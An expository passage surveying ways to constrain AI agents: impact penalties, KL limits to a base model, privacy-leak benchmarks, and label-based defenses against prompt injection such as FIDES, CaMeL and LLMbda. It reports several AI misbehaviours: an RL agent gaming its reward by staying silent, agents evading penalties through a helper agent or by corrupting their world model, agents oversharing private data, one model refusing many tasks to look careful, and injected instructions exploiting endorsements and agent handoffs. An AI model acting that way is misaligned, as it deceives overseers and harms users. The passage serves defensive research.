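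Chaotic systems are also a problem. If moving around changes next month's weather, every action has a large impact, so any penalty strong enough to prevent real harm would also stop the agent from doing anything. Better prediction makes this worse, as in the apricot example. Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, would help with changes that nobody can predict. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method that did this.

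The agent also needs to know which effects are bad. In their example, an AI that runs a chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste, so it may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. No value of μ fixes this. If the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage it from doing so. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI measures impact by the mass it moves. A slight push to the Earth's orbit, whose effect grows over a billion years, would then count as a far larger impact than killing everyone.

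They also describe how an agent can avoid penalties on its own abilities by building a second agent, or persuading a person, to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. Since the agent calculates its impact with its own model of the world, it may also have a reason to corrupt that model.

Krakovna and colleagues ran their experiments in simple grid games. Their exact measure compares every pair of states, which makes it impractical for anything more complex. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extended the approach of Turner and colleagues to arbitrary scoring functions. It adjusts the penalty for impact while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This improves on lowering μ by trial and error, but a low long-run rate could still include one irreversible disaster.

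### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models commonly use a different limit, training the model to earn reward but penalizing it for moving away from a base model that predicts human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) says that all the leading language models of the time were trained this way. The penalty is KL(π‖β), where π is the new policy and β is the base. It resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of detection, because it measures how much evidence the behavior would give an observer that the new policy, and not the base, is acting.

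The agent gets an infinite penalty for doing something the base never does, but a penalty of about 10 nats for always doing something the base does once in 22,000 conversations. A limit on how much probability the agent may shift would instead let it move that amount to the action with the highest reward, even if a trusted person would never take it.

The guarantee is good if β is the trusted policy itself. In practice, β is only a prediction of what trusted people would do. Suppose they never take a certain action, but the predictor gives it a 1% chance because of uncertainty. By the usual measure of accuracy, the predictor's divergence from the people is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the predictor has a penalty of zero, but it sometimes takes that action, so its divergence from the people is infinite.

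Cohen and colleagues prove that better prediction doesn't solve this. Their predictor, ξ, considers every computable pattern of behavior and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now, U the agent's goal, and v any value below the best achievable. Then some policy π scores above v while, in bits,

KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)).

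K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ(h) is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that plans ahead. The proof has three steps:

1. For every program that predicts the trusted people, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then pursues U.
2. Since E had never happened, both programs fit the past equally well. If the longer one has n extra bits, the predictor gives it at least 1/2ⁿ as much weight.
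3. The agent can therefore pursue U from now on for a penalty of at most n bits in total, however long it lives.

More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem doesn't cover budgets smaller than n bits. But if n is 1,000 and the agent takes a million actions, such a budget averages less than 0.001 bits per action, which may be too little for training to achieve much. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build.

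To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher. The unmodified Mixtral played the student. The agent got more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply earned a middling 0.5. The agent's KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student mostly said nothing in reply. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, because the base model predicts more empty turns once a conversation contains several. The 10-nat agent was less successful at this. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small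 average divergence per word doesn't rule out this behavior.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If so, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that predicts them. That figure is a guess, and silence is a mild failure. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple behavior that people rarely show while staying close to the predictor. It didn't test whether the strategies with the highest reward are generally simple, which the theorem also depends on.

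The proposed remedy is a more cautious predictor. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the predictor gives it 0%. As long as the correct model is in the set, an AI that stays within a KL budget of this predictor is guaranteed to stay within the same budget of the people themselves.

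The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. It needs less help over time, but at first the predictor may find hardly any action that all its models allow. Nobody has a practical way to build the predictor for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to approximate it with a handful of models when a mistake could be catastrophic, because the correct model may not be among them.

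## Can the model be trusted with the rule, or must it be enforced from outside?

Without such a predictor, developers who want an assistant to keep its user's secrets can trust the language model's own judgment about who should know what, or they can run the model inside ordinary software that checks each action before it takes effect. Tests from 2026 give some idea of how good the models' judgment is on its own.

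### Agents without outside checks

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks in simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent comes across the candidate's background check and puts details from it in the message, although the manager doesn't need them. Nobody attacks the agents or asks them for private facts, and they can finish every task without disclosing any.

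To decide what was private, the researchers had a language model judge each item from three points of view, ranging from strict about privacy to unconcerned. An item counted as private only if sharing it was judged inappropriate from all three. Another check compared the disclosure with the text of a privacy law or regulation. The agents didn't see any of these judgments.

Each agent is a model combined with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and basic instructions. The table shows seven of the twelve agents. A leak means the agent sent at least one private item to someone who shouldn't have it.

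| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
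| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Leaks are probably much rarer in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues reworded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. The comparisons are more informative. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in one framework than in another, so testing the model alone would not be enough to establish how an agent behaves. Agents were also more careful with facts that look sensitive, leaking credit card details 17.1% of the time on average and personal preferences 84.7%.

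*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 tasks in a simulated workspace with a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list and three other applications. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of the tasks. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. Claude sent all 12 items, including the ones about a vet and a dry cleaner. The tasks came from a search for situations in which agents leak, so Goel and Gurevych use the rates only to compare agents.

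More capable models don't reliably leak less. Among the agents that completed over 75% of Goel and Gurevych's tasks, the leak rate on attempted tasks ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed the most tasks. Across all 15 agents, those that completed more tasks tended to leak more, though with so few agents this could be chance. In AgentCIScope, Claude Opus 5 leaked less than the less powerful Claude Sonnet 5, but Gemini 3.8 Flash completed almost every task and leaked the most.

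An agent can also look careful because it refuses many tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of Goel and Gurevych's tasks, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

### Training and prompting for better judgment

A message that leaks nothing may still leave out what the recipient needs. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured both leaks and omissions. In the study, 599 people compared pairs of agents' responses in invented scenarios and marked whether each response leaked something sensitive or omitted something relevant. Language models then used these annotations as a guide to score new responses to 200 test scenarios.

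OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, leaking in 23.3% of its responses, omitting something in 18.3%, and making neither mistake in 63.2%. A prompt that stressed privacy cut its leaks to 14.5% and raised the share of responses with neither mistake to 70.7%. Three small open models leaked in 56% to 75% of their responses, so very weak models seem to have worse judgment. But among the stronger models, GPT-5.4-mini leaked less than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

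Tamber and colleagues then trained the small models. For each practice scenario, the model wrote four responses, and a judge model compared them in pairs. The judge could read people's comments on two earlier responses to the same scenario, and the responses it preferred earned more reward. Training cut the leak rate of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 56.1% to 28.6%. Omissions barely changed, and the share of responses with neither a leak nor an omission rose from 19.1% to 32.6%.

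The choice of reward mattered. In another version, the reward came from a model trained to predict people's preferences and their judgments about leaks, but not their judgments about omissions. Leaks fell to 27.8%, but omissions rose from 53.4% to 62.4%, so part of the improvement came from withholding useful information. The largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would help the leading models.

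Goel and Gurevych got a large improvement from instructions alone. One version required the agent to name the recipient and the norms for sharing with that recipient before writing anything. Averaged over three models, the leak rate on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The models apparently contained much of the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it without a reminder.

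Training cannot make a model satisfy everyone, because people disagree about what counts as a leak. Tamber and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other about 78% of the time on whether a response leaked something, compared with about half the time expected by chance.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

All these agents were trying to help their users, and nobody was trying to mislead the agents. Agents also have to withstand prompt injection, the attack Dongol studied, in which the text an agent reads contains hidden instructions.

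*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with an older problem in which websites mistook part of a user's input for a database command. Programmers solved the older problem by setting the command's structure before adding the input. Natural language lacks the kind of grammar that makes this possible in a database language, and a model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text.

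Training makes models more resistant to attack but doesn't guarantee that they will resist. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, against attackers who adapted their attempts in coding environments. The attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues also cite a study of twelve published defenses, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their original tests. Attackers who knew how the defenses worked got past most of them over 90% of the time.

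### Labels and checks

Label tracking takes the final decision away from the model. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) used it at Microsoft to build an agent called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The software around the model attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, based on its source. The confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it.

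The labels have an order that determines where data may go. Trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, and public data may go into a secret file, but not the reverse. If a label lists who may read the data, readers may be removed from the list as the data moves, but not added.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each original label. This is called the join, written ⊔. Joining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. For lists of readers, the join is the overlap. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then

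{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C},

so only B and C may read a summary of both. Since nobody can reliably trace which parts of a conversation influenced a language model's answer, FIDES gives the answer the join of everything the model received.

Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- If an action has consequences, such as a bank transfer, the decision to take it and all its details must come from trusted data.
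- If an action sends information to people, all of them must be on the list of readers for that information.

The program doesn't have to detect attacks, because malicious and harmless emails get the same label and neither can trigger a transfer.

However, this would make an ordinary agent nearly useless after it read its first email. The email's text would be in the conversation, so everything the model wrote from then on would be untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable. The main model, called the planner, receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents.

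When a task requires a model to read the text, FIDES uses a second model that has no tools. This idea comes from a design the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. An injected instruction can still make the second model give a wrong answer, but that model can't send or delete anything. Its answer goes into another variable, which keeps the untrusted label.

### One email task in FIDES

Suppose a user asks FIDES to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

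1. The planner calls the tool that reads email. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and gives the planner its name.
2. The planner has the second model check the variable for a meeting request. FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no and stores it in a new variable, with a label that records both that it is untrusted and that it has only two possible values.
3. The planner looks at this answer. If it is no, the task is finished.
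4. If it is yes, the planner has the second model extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format. These go into a third variable, which the planner doesn't read.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the third variable. The policy program checks the labels, and FIDES creates the event.

The strict rule for actions with consequences would block the last step, because an email influenced both the decision and the details. The policy therefore needs two exceptions, one to accept a decision that depends on a single untrusted yes or no, and one to let untrusted details into the calendar. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. Someone could still get an invented meeting into the calendar, but the text of the email can't give the planner a new task.

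If the user asked FIDES to send a summary of the emails to a manager, FIDES would also apply the rule about readers and refuse if the manager wasn't allowed to read one of them. The refusal may be wrong, since users often want to share what they have received. A designer could drop this rule for requests that nothing untrusted has influenced, assuming that the user intended the disclosure.

### What the defenses cost

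Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no defense, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES but with its policy checks turned off, 21 succeeded. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real.

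The checks also stopped every attack on a simple agent that tracked labels without hiding anything. Hiding text lets FIDES complete more tasks. On average across the four environments, the undefended agent completed about 84% of tasks, the simple agent with checks 42%, and FIDES 50%. With o1, which was better at reasoning, FIDES's advantage over the simple agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

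The perfect security score depends partly on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but someone labeling a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which attacks will come.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, has the planner write a complete program before any untrusted data arrives. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. As in FIDES, a model without tools reads the untrusted text, and the software tracks where each value came from and checks it before each tool call. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's own results, in which it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack and an undefended agent completed 84%, with CaMeL using almost three times as much text.

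In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They wrote an agent in it and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, combining each task with nine attacks and running each combination three times on each of three models. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. The table compares the defenses.

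| Defense | Test | Tasks completed | Comparison | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label checks without hiding | All environments, GPT-4o | 42% | 84% with no defense | 0 |
| FIDES | All environments, GPT-4o | 50% | 84% with no defense | 0 |
| CaMeL | All environments under attack, o3 | 77% | 84% with no defense | 0 within its threat model |
| CaMeL | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 66.7% with its policy checks off | 0 |
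| LLMbda | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 75% | 66.7% for CaMeL with its policy checks off | 2 of 432 |

Banking is hard for these defenses because some tasks require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. The rule against acting on untrusted data forbids this. In LLMbda, the planner can make an exception, called an endorsement, that marks a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. The planner must write the endorsement into its plan before it sees any of the data. With one of the models, Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 75% of the tasks with endorsements and 62.5% without them.

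Both successful attacks exploited an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsements, the agent blocked this attack. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of label tracking in general, because a real bill and a false one have the same labels.

The comparison between LLMbda and CaMeL is rough. It covers only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 points or more, and the LLMbda agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies. Labels also account for only part of the LLMbda agent's security. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning before reading was enough to defeat it.

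### What the guarantees leave out

FIDES proves a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Let g be the effect of a particular sequence of actions on the stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two sets of stored data that look the same to an outsider but contain different secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look the same to the outsider.

Explicit secrecy holds the sequence of actions fixed. But an agent may choose different actions for different secrets, and the definition ignores what an outsider can infer from that choice. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential test result, then sends a colleague one of two standard messages, "See you Monday" or "I'll be away on Monday". Neither message contains secret data, so explicit secrecy holds, but a colleague who knows how the assistant chooses can work out the result.

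Noninterference would rule this out. But Costa and colleagues point out that enforcing it would essentially mean blocking every tool that might write somewhere public once the agent had called a tool that might read a secret. An assistant that had opened one confidential document could then no longer post a public message about anything. Still, the gap in explicit secrecy is real. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, found that outsiders could infer hidden information about a user from a personalized agent's visible choices.

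CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found places where its tracking loses information. CaMeL adds a label only when an instruction runs, but an instruction that doesn't run can also reveal a secret, as in Cohen's program, where b stayed at 40. Information is also lost in the loop that retries a failed plan, because that loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels.

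LLMbda covers both cases. It proves a form of noninterference, verified by the proof checker Lean, for every program in the language, including programs a model writes while the agent runs. Because language models are partly random, the theorem compares probabilities. If two starting points differ only in data an observer is not allowed to see, and runs from both always finish, the observer sees each outcome with the same probability from either one.

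The theorem makes an exception for runs that don't finish, for example because a check stops them. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the two runs finish with outcome q, as the observer sees it. Then

½ · Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (m + n)/2,

where m and n are the chances that each run doesn't finish. If those chances are 2% and 4%, the difference on the left is at most 3 percentage points. This bounds what one run reveals, and repeated runs could reveal more. Garby and colleagues therefore put their retry loop inside the language, where the agent practices its plan on an artificial bank account before it runs the plan on the one in the test.

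A second theorem shows that endorsements can't weaken the protection of secrets, however the planner uses them. They can weaken the protection against untrusted data, as happened in the two successful attacks. It is still unclear how much the stricter rule about secrets hinders useful work, because the banking tasks that needed endorsements involved untrusted files, not confidential ones. The bank's tools were part of the program, but the theorem doesn't cover outside services that the program doesn't describe.

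All these guarantees assume that the labels are correct. FIDES and similar systems normally trust what the user types, so if a user pastes in a stranger's text, they treat it as the user's own. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a forgotten label removes the protection without warning.

### Attackers who adapt, and agents that call other agents

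Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for outside enforcement comes from tests against fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of test on which the twelve broken defenses did well. They tested whether Progent, a defense that limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, would break too. On AgentDojo, with a small open model, Progent cut the success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

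This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one hand-written attack on one weak model. Stronger, automatically optimized attacks were left for later work. For FIDES and LLMbda, the proofs are a better reason for confidence than any list of failed attacks, because they hold whatever an email contains. An attacker who adapts would have to look for a wrong label, a careless exception or an action that doesn't go through the check.

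The connection between two agents can be a gap of this kind. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent hands parts of a task to others, each protected by CaMeL. The first agent keeps untrusted text away from its own planner. But if it includes that text in a request to another agent, the second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, and so trusts the text. An attack succeeded for this reason in a demonstration with three protected agents. A simple chain of agents is enough for this failure, whereas McCullough's secure components failed only when they formed a loop.

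The remedy is to send instructions and data separately and keep the labels on the data. The second agent's planner then reads only the instructions. In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with this remedy. The groups completed fewer tasks with it, but the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models. These tests covered only attempts to change which actions the agents take, because the researchers turned off CaMeL's policies on what data the agents may send.

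### Where labels need judgment

Labeling the background check as readable only by recruiting staff could have prevented the disclosure to the hiring manager. But Guo and colleagues deliberately put private facts in the same documents as the facts each task needed, so a label on the whole document would also block the legitimate update. To let the update through, someone would have to label individual sentences, and the right label for a sentence may depend on who is asking and why.

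Goel and Gurevych tested a check that lacked that context. A separate model removed private information from each message before the agent sent it, but wasn't told what the task was. The share of tasks with leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share completed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter also removed information the recipient needed. The better prompts cut leaks almost as much, and the agents completed more tasks than before.

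Outside checks therefore suit actions whose worst result is unacceptable and whose limits are easy to state, such as payments and messages to strangers. They can enforce those limits even when an attacker has fooled the model. The model's judgment is still needed to decide what to write in a permitted message, where a mistake usually does less harm and a fixed rule would often be wrong.

The hardest part is deciding who should make exceptions to the rule. LLMbda leaves these exceptions, called endorsements, to the planner, which at least makes them before it has read anything an attacker wrote. A designer could have the user approve each one instead, but Costa and colleagues warn that people get tired of such requests, and attackers can trick them into agreeing.
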